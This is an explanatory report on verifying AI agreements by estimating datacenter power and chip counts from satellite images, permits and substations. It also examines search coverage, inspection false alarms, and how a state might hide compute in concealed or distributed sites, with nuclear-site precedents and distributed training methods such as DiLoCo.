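Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, this means an 80% chance that the true value is between 71 and 140 MW.

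Few direct measurements support that error range. Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. In other cases it compared the cooling model's predictions with a less direct figure, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. The largest errors were worse before Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data. The close fit therefore partly reflects that adjustment, and the model could be less accurate at a new site.

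Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it. The Federation of American Scientists points out that satellite images show how many fans a tower has but not how fast they turn. Epoch AI has not seen errors as large as a factor of two in practice. But it can only check sites for which someone has released figures, so its checks are weak evidence about sites whose owners are trying to mislead observers.

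An error of a factor of 1.4 is small enough for a verifier to tell a 100 MW site from a 10 MW one, but too large to check a declaration closely. If an owner declares 50,000 chips and the estimate from the cooling agrees exactly, the true number could still be anywhere from about 36,000 to 70,000 within the normal error. The owner could therefore have as many as 20,000 undeclared chips in the building.

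The error can be much larger if analysts misidentify the cooling equipment. When Epoch AI applied its cooling tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater datacenter in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the equipment was air-cooled condensers, which do not evaporate water. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* describes a sealed loop of liquid and 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 metres) across, which blow air over metal fins.

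Big fans look much alike from above, but a fan that only blows air over fins removes far less heat than one on a tower that evaporates water. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building's IT power at 369 MW, or about 2 MW per fan, while the tower formula gives 15 MW of cooling for each of the slightly smaller fans at Omaha. The analysts noticed the mistake at Fairwater because their estimate was about four times too high, and they might have accepted one that was only 50% too high.

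Forecasts for the whole Fairwater site have changed a lot too. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected total power use of 3.3 gigawatts from four buildings by late 2027, but warned that this estimate was more speculative than its others. By July 2026, Epoch AI expected 2.26 gigawatts of IT power from eleven buildings in 2028, or about 2.7 gigawatts in total at a peak PUE of 1.2. Some of the difference arose because Microsoft had replaced the original design for part of the site with a plan for nine buildings. The latest figures use company statements and regulatory filings, and Epoch AI doesn't list its cooling model among the methods.

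Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside for the analysts to count, and Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover them. The analysts have to use other evidence, such as permits, to estimate how many of Amazon's Trainium chips are inside. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as AI chips use more power per square metre. Even if it does, the buildings Amazon has already filled will remain hard to measure from above.

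### Checking one source against another

Because any one method can fail, Epoch AI looks for several independent estimates of the same site. At Abilene, it had six estimates of each building's total power, some from direct reports of power capacity and others from the cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, a spread of 37% from lowest to highest, even though Abilene is unusually well documented. Epoch AI judged 147 MW the most trustworthy.

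Later evidence supports a figure near the bottom of that range. In September 2026, Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, said it had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer, with a combined 618 MW. That is 103 MW of IT power per building, the same figure that Crusoe, the site's builder, had reported earlier. The two companies are partners in the project, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent measurements. The electrical equipment also fits, since eight buildings at 147 MW each would need 1,176 MW and the site has substations of 200 MW and 1,000 MW.

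Permits describe only what the owner plans. A recent image of the cooling equipment shows what is there now, but estimating megawatts from it introduces a large error. If the estimates from the two sources are similar, both are less likely to be badly wrong.

Analysts can make similar comparisons outside the United States. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a study of Huawei's Horinger datacenter in Inner Mongolia. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news report on the study, the cooling equipment suggested a capacity of 286 MW for the four buildings with dense cooling. Epoch AI compared this with the site's 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators. The lowest of the three figures is about a quarter below the highest, so the method seems to give reasonable power estimates in China too.

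Cooling also helped identify which parts of the Horinger site were for AI. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, builders began clearing land for three zones in October 2023. Only two later received enough cooling to suggest AI computing, and all the buildings in Epoch AI's estimate are in those two.

The Federation of American Scientists examined a harder case, xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, which has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Epoch AI's estimates of the site's power ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. The Federation considers this consistent with the published 300 MW, but the wide range makes it a weak test.

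Estimating from the substations worked better. The Federation's figure of about 150 MW for the third substation was broadly right. In May 2025, the local utility announced that xAI was receiving 150 MW, including 142 MW from a newly built substation. Another substation was under construction to supply a further 150 MW. But a substation's capacity is only the most it can supply, and it excludes power generated on site. An estimate based on the grid connection and permits would have missed xAI's 20 extra gas turbines.

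### When a finished building starts running

Cooling equipment indicates how much power a building can use when full. A new building may have few chips for months, and even an established AI datacenter typically uses on average only 60 to 80% of its power capacity, according to Epoch AI. Analysts therefore look for signs of activity before they count a building as operational.

At Horinger these signs included water vapour, parked cars and coloured fringes around the cooling fans. The fringes appear because a satellite can record different colours at slightly different moments, and a spinning fan moves between them. In March 2026, one building had its cooling towers but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI decided that it was not yet running at full capacity. By 12 May the building looked complete, the fans were turning and there were cars outside, so Epoch AI counted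 it.

Such judgements can still be wrong by weeks or months. Two more buildings at Abilene looked complete in an image from 24 March 2026, and Epoch AI had expected them to bring the site to about 600 MW of total power by 1 April. On 22 April, Oracle implied in a post that only the first two buildings were running. Epoch AI then moved its estimated date to late May in its *Changelog*.

The same log contains a more serious correction, to the estimate for Meta's Prometheus datacenter in Ohio. An industry expert familiar with the project told Epoch AI that one of the buildings was not for AI. Another five were ordinary production datacenters, and Epoch AI had wrongly thought that Meta had refitted them with 129,000 H100s. Removing all six buildings reduced the projected total from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI learned of both mistakes from people who knew what was happening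 inside the buildings.

Announcements can be misleading too. Khazna planned a 100 MW site at Ajman, with 20 computer halls of 5 MW each. In October 2024, it said the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025. The Federation of American Scientists calls this an aggressive schedule because most datacenters take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation. In April 2025, around the time of its doubtful claim about the steel structures, Khazna said the first phase would be ready in December 2026.

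The satellite images fit the later date much better. In mid-November 2025, after the original opening date, builders were still working on the roof. Anyone who had relied on the first announcement would have counted 100 MW of capacity about 15 months too soon. The images were less useful for checking the 100 MW figure, since builders install the cooling equipment late in construction.

### Why power does not identify the chips

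Omaha has about 1.4 times Horinger's IT power but about 2.5 times its estimated computing power. Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, or 476 per megawatt, while Omaha has about 199,000 on 237 MW, or 840 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Papillion*, *Google Mesa* and Council Bluffs entries give ratios from 426 to 1,585 per megawatt for those three sites.

| Site | Chips that Epoch AI thinks are there | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
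|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Papillion | TPU v4, v5e, v5p | 237 | 101,000 | 426 |
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910B, 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |
| Google Omaha | TPU v5e, v5p, v6e, v7 | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia B200, B300 | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Google Council Bluffs (East) | TPU v5e, v5p, v6e, v7 | 237 | 339,000 | 1,430 |
| Google Mesa | TPU v5p, v6e | 183 | 290,000 | 1,585 |

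The three sites with 237 MW all belong to Google, and each has three operational buildings of 79 MW. Yet Council Bluffs has more than three times as many H100-equivalents as Papillion, a difference that can't be seen from the power figures alone. Epoch AI assumes that Papillion has older chips because its buildings opened earlier. Some of the gap between Council Bluffs and Omaha may come from changes in Epoch AI's assumptions, since it updated the two entries a month apart.

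The analysts infer which chips are in a building from who owns it, when it opened, and separate estimates of which chips each company has bought. Epoch AI bases these estimates mainly on company statements, financial disclosures and research by industry analysts. It assumes that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. For example, it assumes a Google datacenter operational in early 2026 has a mixture of TPU v6e and v7 chips, and a Microsoft one operational by the second quarter of 2025 has Nvidia B200s. These are sensible guesses for a company that buys large numbers of the latest chips, but they are less reliable for an owner that buys chips secretly or moves old ones between sites.

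Xataka reports an estimate that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Huawei says the 910C performs about 76% as well as an H100. Chinese chips also do less work per watt. The article cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient. This is consistent with Abilene having 2.6 times as many H100-equivalents per megawatt.

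Chip estimates also have to account for empty racks. Epoch AI reduces its estimates for the Horinger buildings because rack occupancy in the surrounding development area is reportedly only about 76%. Satellite images can't show how many racks are empty, and the number of chips could differ with occupancy even if the cooling equipment were the same.

A revision at another Huawei site, Wuhu, shows how much the assumed mix of chips can matter. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the site's estimated computing power by 45%, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI had changed its view of which chips were inside. The site's estimated electrical power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch AI had previously assumed that the site held about 100,000 Ascend 910Cs. It now thinks there are only 22,800, along with other Ascend models and 83,600 H20s, a slower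 Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market.

That is a bigger change than the usual error in IT power. Even if the power estimate were right, a site with 170 MW could have anywhere from 72,000 H100-equivalents at the lowest ratio in the table to 270,000 at the highest. The Federation notes that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on AI computing, argued in late 2024 that images show little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. Epoch AI's later results suggest Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power capacity, but they were right about the type of chip, which Epoch AI still has to infer from other information.

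This limits how far a verifier can use the method as a check on chip tracking. Analysts estimate power from fans, substations and permits, independently of the chip register, but their estimate of chips also depends on knowing what the owner has bought. If false sales records hide a purchase, an analyst who relies on them will assume the wrong chips.

Epoch AI's figures for the chips xAI owns come from its analysis of xAI's datacenters, so using them to identify the chips in those datacenters would be circular. To avoid this, Epoch AI uses only ownership data from other sources. A verifier would have no such data for an undeclared site with an unknown owner. It could estimate the site's power, but would probably have to send inspectors inside to find out which chips were using it.

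## How many AI datacenters do searches find, and how small?

The most complete public search for AI datacenters, run by Epoch AI, has found an estimated 46% of the AI computing capacity that companies have deployed worldwide (90% interval 30% to 79%, as of 3 December 2026). That is a large share for an outside group, but it is weak evidence of how well a search would find secret sites, because Epoch AI learns of most datacenters from news reports, company announcements and other people's lists.

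### How Epoch AI estimates its coverage

Nobody has a full list of AI datacenters against which Epoch AI could check its own, so it compares computing power instead:

coverage = H100-equivalents at the sites found / H100-equivalents deployed worldwide

The first number comes from satellite images, permits and assumptions about which chips each owner has installed. The worldwide total comes from Epoch AI's chip sales database, which covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. That database relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The interval is wide because both numbers could be well off.

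Smuggling should not distort the estimate much, because chips diverted after a sale are already in the sales figures. But chips that a factory made without reporting them would be missing from the worldwide total, which would make the estimated coverage too high.

Epoch AI's database covered a quickly rising share of the world's AI computing power at first. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the share at about 15%, from 13 large American sites. Its *AI data centers* put the share at 44% in September 2026, from 86 sites. By early December the database had 99 sites, but coverage had risen by only two percentage points. The newer additions are probably smaller than the original 13, and the world's stock of chips keeps growing, so Epoch AI has to keep adding capacity to the database just to maintain its coverage.

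The 99 sites have a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. If the rest of the world's AI chips do as much work per watt as the chips at these sites, about 18 gigawatts are outside the database. The ends of the interval give 4 and 37 gigawatts. Eighteen gigawatts is enough for 1,800 sites of 10 megawatts each.

Most of that capacity is probably not secret. Epoch AI gives priority to large sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and warns that the many sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and match 15.7 million of them (78%) to the company that owns them, so an analyst could name the owner of many of the chips outside the database without knowing which building they are in.

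### Sites that nobody announces

Epoch AI finds candidate datacenters through company announcements, news outlets, social media, other databases and its own earlier list of more than 500 computing clusters. That list relied mainly on public disclosures and media reports. Its analysts usually use satellite images later, to find the exact plot or measure the equipment.

In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain describes the aim as giving the public the kind of information that insiders already have. That is more modest than the search for secret facilities that the title suggests.

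Other catalogues start from lists too. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) counted 2,132 datacenters of all kinds in the contiguous United States using web listings and a commercial provider's data, then checked them against maps and imagery. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) began with vendors' records, matched the addresses to building outlines, and had people check each building in overhead images. It warns that an address can lead to the wrong building on a campus, and that a recently built site may not appear in the images. The Federation of American Scientists built its satellite study on Epoch AI's project, so it isn't an independent search either.

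If a government kept a site out of the news, permit databases and commercial listings, the site would probably never become a candidate. Nobody could detect the omission from Epoch AI's coverage estimate, because a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would hold less than 1% of the 15 million that existed in January 2026, and including it would barely change the estimate.

Two independent searches would help because their overlap can be used to estimate how many sites both missed. Suppose one search finds 100 sites and another finds 80, with 40 sites in common. The second search found 40% of the first one's sites, which suggests that it finds about 40% of all sites, so the total would be about 80 / 0.4 = 200. Ecologists use this method to count animals. It doesn't work on the existing catalogues because they draw on the same announcements and listings. A site missing from one is likely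 to be missing from all of them, so the calculated total would be too low.

Public records also contain little information about China's datacenters, which are the ones its rivals would most want to know about. Most of the sites in Epoch AI's database are in the United States. In *Compute at Scale*, a survey of the datacenter industry, Pilz and Heim (2023) concluded from the lack of public information that China probably has many unreported datacenters.

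### A test of satellite images alone

A fairer test of detection would measure whether someone can recognise a datacenter from above without using the news. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one such test, of a classifier that Joshua Clymer released in 2025. The classifier is a program that identifies which satellite images show a datacenter.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program recognised every site in the sample with a power capacity above 10 MW and missed all four sites below that, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. According to a note in the data, the smallest is a small university cluster. They conclude that satellites reliably detect datacenters above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and might miss smaller ones.

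The sample only weakly supports a limit at exactly 10 MW. It had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program could start to fail anywhere in that range. Four misses are also too few to show reliably how often the program would find a small site. A program that finds 53% of small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in twenty.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of sites above 10 MW, which matters just as much. If there were ten, a program with a true detection rate of 74% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of finding them all. If there were 50, a program would need a true detection rate of about 94% to have the same chance.

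They don't give a false-alarm rate either. Without one, a perfect detection rate is hard to interpret, since a program that flagged every building on Earth would also find every datacenter. Clymer's program didn't flag everything, because it missed the four small sites. But most classifiers produce a score, and the user chooses the score that counts as a detection. Lowering that threshold finds more datacenters but also wrongly flags more buildings, such as supermarkets.

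Recognising datacenters is also different from searching for them. Clymer could count misses only at sites already known to be datacenters. If those sites came from public lists, they probably looked more like typical datacenters than a random selection would. Amazon's standard buildings are one reason for doubt, because they have no obvious fans outside and a program that looked for cooling equipment might miss them.

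Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge how much they rely on this one study. They think it shows that sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents can be detected, but doesn't establish the smallest detectable size. Researchers might find smaller sites with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

### From 10 megawatts down to 100 kilowatts

The better argument for a limit of around 10 MW is based on cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of three sizes and ask whether the equipment at each would look out of place.

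A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents must remove about 10 MW of heat. It usually uses a row of tall cooling towers on the ground or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The computers could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, which is unusually small for a building with cooling towers. *Cooling towers in commercial buildings* (2024), from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), reports that in the agency's 2018 survey, 43% of commercial buildings above 200,000 square feet (about 18,500 square metres) had a cooling tower, compared with about 3% of smaller ones. EIA left the cooling tower answers out of its public data file because towers are visible from outside and could reveal which building a record describes.

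Three per cent is still a lot of buildings, because the same survey counted 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States. Only 49,000 of them were above 200,000 square feet. That means about 21,000 large buildings and well over 100,000 smaller ones had a cooling tower. Factories, which the survey doesn't cover, would add more. Flagging every modest building with a cooling tower would overwhelm an analyst, who has to look instead for towers that are far too big for the building.

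Datacenters with 1,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 MW, don't have cooling towers. The designs that Vertiv and Schneider Electric sell for this size instead use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad. Each can remove roughly a megawatt of heat, so the site needs only one or two, plus perhaps a spare. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices have the same boxes. Central chillers serve 3% of American commercial buildings and 19% of commercial floor space.

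That 3% is no higher than the share with cooling towers, so the type of equipment can't be the whole explanation. Not all of the world's largest AI datacenters use towers either. Stargate Abilene has a great many air-cooled chillers instead. The mismatch between the amount of cooling and the size of the building becomes less noticeable as sites get smaller.

The number of ordinary buildings that could need as much cooling as a datacenter rises steeply as the datacenter gets smaller. A rule of thumb for offices is about 100 watts of cooling per square metre, so 10 MW would cool an office building of 100,000 square metres. Fewer than 9,000 commercial buildings in the United States are that big. One megawatt would cool 10,000 square metres, and about 140,000 buildings are at least that size. These counts are upper limits, because many of the buildings are warehouses that need much less cooling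 than offices.

There is almost nothing to notice at a site with 100 H100-equivalents. It draws about 100 kilowatts and fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Vertiv sells such a container with two to six small cooling units inside, which release their heat through outdoor condensers the size of ordinary air-conditioning equipment. About 2.5 million American commercial buildings, or 43% of them, have packaged air-conditioning units of this kind. A drone would give a sharper picture of the condensers, but they would still look like ordinary equipment.

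| Size of site | Usual cooling | US commercial buildings with that type of equipment | US commercial buildings large enough to need that much cooling | Datacenters of at least that power worldwide, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents (10 MW) | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | About 180,000 (towers) | Fewer than 9,000 | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents (1 MW) | Air-cooled chillers | About 180,000 (central chillers) | About 140,000 | Between 335 and 30,000 |
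| 100 H100-equivalents (100 kW) | Small units with outdoor condensers | About 2.5 million | About 1.7 million | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The datacenter counts come from Pilz and Heim, who estimated that the world had about 140 datacenters above 100 MW and about 400 between 10 and 100 MW. They added up the sites that large technology companies reported, then checked the total against the industry's electricity use. They gave 70% intervals for their estimates, but think even these ranges leave out many company-owned and Chinese sites. The figures date from 2023, before much of the AI building boom.

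Pilz and Heim give no datacenter count for 1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that it is between roughly 1,325 and 30,000, but 1,325 is the top of the range for 10 MW, so the safe lower bound is 335, the bottom of that range.

Even the number of datacenters that nobody is hiding is uncertain. Pilz and Heim cite one published count of just under 5,000 worldwide. Another source lists more than 8,500 datacenters that rent out space, which would imply about 21,000 in total if such sites are 40% of the industry. A verifier who found an unfamiliar datacenter could not assume it was secret, because it might just be missing from the lists.

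As sites get smaller, electricity records become less useful at about the same rate as images, because more ordinary customers have a similar load. At 10 MW, cryptocurrency mines alone are a large group of such customers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each. At 100 kW, the load could belong to any of millions of ordinary businesses.

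Whether a detection limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents is good enough depends on the rule the verifier has to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten compared several proposals. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the limit at 10^25, and two others would set it at 10^27. At the peak rate used to define an H100-equivalent, a site with 10,000 of them would take about 19 months to reach 10^27 operations, but only 14 hours to reach 10^24. To reach 10^24, a site with 1,000 would take about six days, and the shipping container with 100 would take two months. Real training runs at a lower rate, often half the peak or less, but sites that satellites have little chance of finding could still exceed a 10^24 limit, even if nobody hides a site or splits the training between several.

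### How many buildings would inspectors visit?

False alarms are the other limit on how small a site the verifier can look for. Scher and Thiergart warn that datacenters may not be distinguishable from other industrial buildings in satellite images.

Take an invented example in which a search produces 1,000 candidate buildings, two of which are hidden AI datacenters. An analyst examines images of all of them, correctly flags both real sites, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

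false alarms = 998 × 0.05 ≈ 50

buildings flagged = 50 + 2 = 52

share of flagged buildings that are real = 2 / 52 ≈ 4%

The analyst is right about 95% of the ordinary buildings, yet 25 of every 26 inspections find nothing. Inspectors would find the second hidden site after about 35 visits on average, but they wouldn't know that there were only two, so they would have to visit all 52.

If an agreement allowed only ten challenge inspections a year, the verifier would need more than five years to check all 52 sites on the list. If it chose ten at random, it would have a 35% chance of visiting at least one real site in the first year. Fifty visits to factories, hospitals and ordinary datacenters would also reduce goodwill toward the verifier, and a host government could cite them as proof that the accusations were baseless.

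If better analysis lowered the false-alarm rate to 1%, the same search would lead to 12 visits. The verifier could also add a second check, such as electricity records, and visit only the buildings that both checks flag. If the second check also had a 5% false-alarm rate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would cut the 50 false alarms to two or three, leaving four or five visits in all.

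The two checks would often wrongly flag the same buildings, because an ordinary datacenter has a lot of cooling equipment and also draws a lot of power day and night. If 20 of the 50 false alarms were ordinary datacenters and the electricity records ruled out none of them, the verifier would have about 24 buildings to visit instead of four or five. Other kinds of evidence, such as chip purchases or a tip from an employee, would better distinguish these sites from AI datacenters.

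Requiring two signs also makes searchers more likely to miss a real site. If each check catches a hidden datacenter 90% of the time, and their misses are unrelated, both checks catch it 81% of the time. The chance that both hidden sites stay on the list is then 0.81 × 0.81, or about 66%.

The example assumes that someone has already narrowed the search to 1,000 buildings. That is plausible in many countries for 10 MW sites, because few buildings need that much cooling. For 1 MW sites, a verifier in the United States might have to start with the 140,000 commercial buildings large enough to need that much cooling for ordinary use. With a 5% false-alarm rate, inspectors would then visit 7,000 buildings that have no AI datacenter.

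## Could a state hide its AI compute?

The search results so far come mostly from datacenters that nobody was disguising. A government that wanted to break an agreement could try to conceal one large site, underground or inside another industry's facility, or spread its chips over many small sites and train a model across them. Published policy papers discuss both possibilities only in general terms, and express more confidence about catching a large site than a network of small ones.

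### Concealing one large site

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* argues that gigawatt-scale projects are very hard to keep secret. In July 2025, about 3,000 people were working at Stargate Abilene, which covers 3.5 square kilometres and will need roughly as much electricity as Seattle. Projects this large often involve several organisations, and vetting everyone is difficult. Cooling is also hard to hide, because a rack of AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary datacenter, and the operator needs large cooling equipment outdoors. Heat from racks in a tunnel would still have to be released somewhere.

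Epoch AI therefore thinks the common comparison with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is misleading, because an AI project on this scale would be much harder to hide. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and kept its purpose from most Americans, but Soviet intelligence learned it from sources inside. A verifier would likewise need only one good source, even if the public never found out.

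The argument is weaker for smaller sites. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 MW, roughly a ninth of the 1,200 MW planned for Abilene. If the workforce shrank in proportion, a little over 300 people could build it, few enough for a government to choose carefully. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think sites near the upper end would be hard to hide. They describe deliberate concealment as under-investigated and the uncertainty as large.

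Koopmanschap and Barten also suggest a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. About 4.5 million of the AI chips they counted have no identified owner. Some 1.12 million of these are attributed to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace many of them, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

That ceiling could be too low, because a government could order a company to move chips that analysts had already matched to that company. But a million H100s in one place would draw about 1.3 gigawatts, and Epoch AI's argument about workers and cooling would apply in full.

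Hiding the chips within another industry would mainly weaken the evidence from electricity use. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* puts the power demand of Bahrain's aluminium smelter at 1.6 gigawatts. An extra 130 megawatts would be only 8% of that, so a verifier looking at total consumption might miss it. The verifier might still notice cooling equipment that a smelter doesn't need.

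*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists underwater datacenters among the sites that inspections would struggle to find. But Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider them a less likely way to evade an agreement than underground or industrially disguised sites. Large training runs need frequent hands-on repairs, which are very difficult inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. Teague and colleagues think only a well-funded state that cared more about secrecy than efficiency could manage it.

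### How secret nuclear sites came to light

Governments have hidden large industrial projects before, and three nuclear sites are especially useful comparisons. Each was exposed before it had produced material for a bomb, but only after years of construction.

Iran began building an underground uranium enrichment plant at Natanz around 2000. About two years later, in August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed the plant at a press conference in Washington. The group said its information came from sources inside Iran, though some later accounts say it came from a foreign intelligence service. IAEA inspectors first visited in February 2003.

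Fordow, another Iranian enrichment plant, is the closest match to an underground datacenter, because Iran built it inside a mountain near Qom. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed it in September 2009, days after Iran told the IAEA that it was building a new plant. American officials said they had been watching the site for several years. Iran said construction began in 2007, but satellite images showed earlier activity there. The three governments did not identify their sources, so it is unclear how much informants contributed.

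Syria started building a nuclear reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, around 2001. It enclosed the reactor in a plain building that hid its typical shape. American analysts noticed the building in satellite images but couldn't tell what it was for. In 2007, photographs from inside, which Israeli agents had reportedly copied from a Syrian official's computer, showed that it was a reactor. Israel bombed the site that September, about six years after construction began.

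Satellites found the building at al-Kibar, and inside information revealed what it was. Similarly, a verifier looking for AI chips would often find a suspicious building but have no way to see what it holds. Building Natanz and Fordow underground did not keep them secret either, at least from governments with strong intelligence services.

The IAEA's inspectors discovered none of the three. According to Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the agency's early system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Inspectors depend heavily on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites, to find secret sites. Governments greatly strengthened the system after Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections. Baker found no known major failure of the strongest version, and found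 that the weapons programmes behind the missed sites were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon.

This record is encouraging, but nobody can count the sites that stayed secret. It also comes from a field where verifiers have a long time to find secret sites, because producing enough uranium or plutonium for a bomb is slow. Those materials are also rare and radioactive, whereas AI chips are ordinary commercial products that emit only heat.

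An AI project could also finish much sooner. Epoch AI found that large AI datacenters take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, and smaller ones can be quicker. xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. 100,000 H100s running at 30% of their peak rate could then perform about 5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, roughly what Epoch AI estimates xAI used to train Grok 4. A state that matched both times would have a finished model after about seven months. A verifier that needed two years to find the site, as with Natanz, would arrive long after someone had copied the model elsewhere.

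*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes using the methods intelligence agencies used against covert weapons programmes, including informants and intercepted communications. Agencies would start from the people and organisations most likely to do forbidden research, rather than from buildings. They could also look for suspicious chip rentals and hiring in financial records, or run sting operations to catch chip owners willing to supply a secret project. The paper still predicts that AI research will be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because datacenters and chips are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint and some research needs few chips.

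### Twenty small sites instead of one

Scher and Thiergart doubt that searches can find secret datacenters, and they give an example to explain why. Suppose a forbidden training run needs 100,000 H100s. A state could split them across 20 sites of 5,000, each drawing about 6 MW. The total is still about 120 MW, but every site is below 10 MW, the level at which the one published satellite test was reliable.

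A state could find the power without great difficulty. Any of the hundreds of existing datacenters above 10 MW would have enough capacity for one of these sites. Some states also have power sources outside the civilian grid. The United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each able to generate tens of megawatts or more. Scher and Thiergart judge that supplying hundreds of megawatts covertly would be non-trivial but feasible.

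The harder part is getting 20 sites to work together on one run. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart supposed, as an illustration, that splitting the run would raise its cost by 30%, which they said a government could easily afford. Whether that figure is realistic depends on how the sites exchange data.

### How separate sites train one model

In the standard method for training a model across several sites, each site keeps a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the training data. After every step, the sites average their corrections to the model and apply the result, so all the copies stay identical. This requires sending a huge amount of data between sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion weights, would take about 5,000 years over typical home upload connections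 of 60 megabits per second.

Google DeepMind researchers published a way round this in 2023, called DiLoCo. Each site trains by itself for a fixed number of steps, H, and then shares only the overall change in its copy. For M sites:

change at site m = shared weights at the last exchange − site m's weights now

average change = (sum of the changes at all M sites) / M

The sites use the average to update the shared weights, and every site starts again from the new version. The update also uses momentum, which keeps some of the direction of earlier updates and gives much better models than plain averaging. Because the sites communicate once every H steps, they send H times less data. The original experiments used H up to 500 with only a small loss of quality. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance problems this creates, notes that such methods could make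 training possible at ordinary internet speeds.

Developers can also shrink the messages. In the Covenant-72B run, described below, each participant sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 values, rounded each to 2 bits, and saved what it had left out for later rounds. This made each message more than 146 times smaller.

These savings make training less efficient, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. According to experiments that Epoch AI cites, training across eight sites takes 1.5 times as much computing as training at one site to get the same result. Epoch AI extends this trend to 10,000 sites and gets a factor of about six. The same calculation for 20 sites gives 1.8, so the 100,000 H100s in Scher and Thiergart's example would do the work of about 56,000 in one place. That is a much larger penalty than 30%, but a determined government might still accept it. The estimate extrapolates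 from small experiments, and newer methods may do better.

Faster connections nearly remove the penalty, because the sites can then exchange corrections after every step. Epoch AI modelled a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites, joined by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre-optic cable. The run would take at most 5% longer than at a single site, and the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the datacenters. Each link would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but the AI model being trained was also far bigger than any that existed.

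An evader would therefore have to choose between efficiency and secrecy. Laying new cables between secret sites would require permits, digging and contractors, which someone could notice. Ordinary connections would avoid that but use the chips less efficiently.

### The largest distributed runs of 2025 and 2026

Companies with fast private networks have already shown that distance is no great barrier to training one model across several datacenters. Google trained its early Gemini models this way. In 2025, NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two datacenters about 1,000 km apart and reached over 96% of the speed of a single site. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the company's Fairwater datacenters as a network of sites supporting one job. These sites are far too large to hide, so they are evidence that the technology works but not that a state could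 conceal it.

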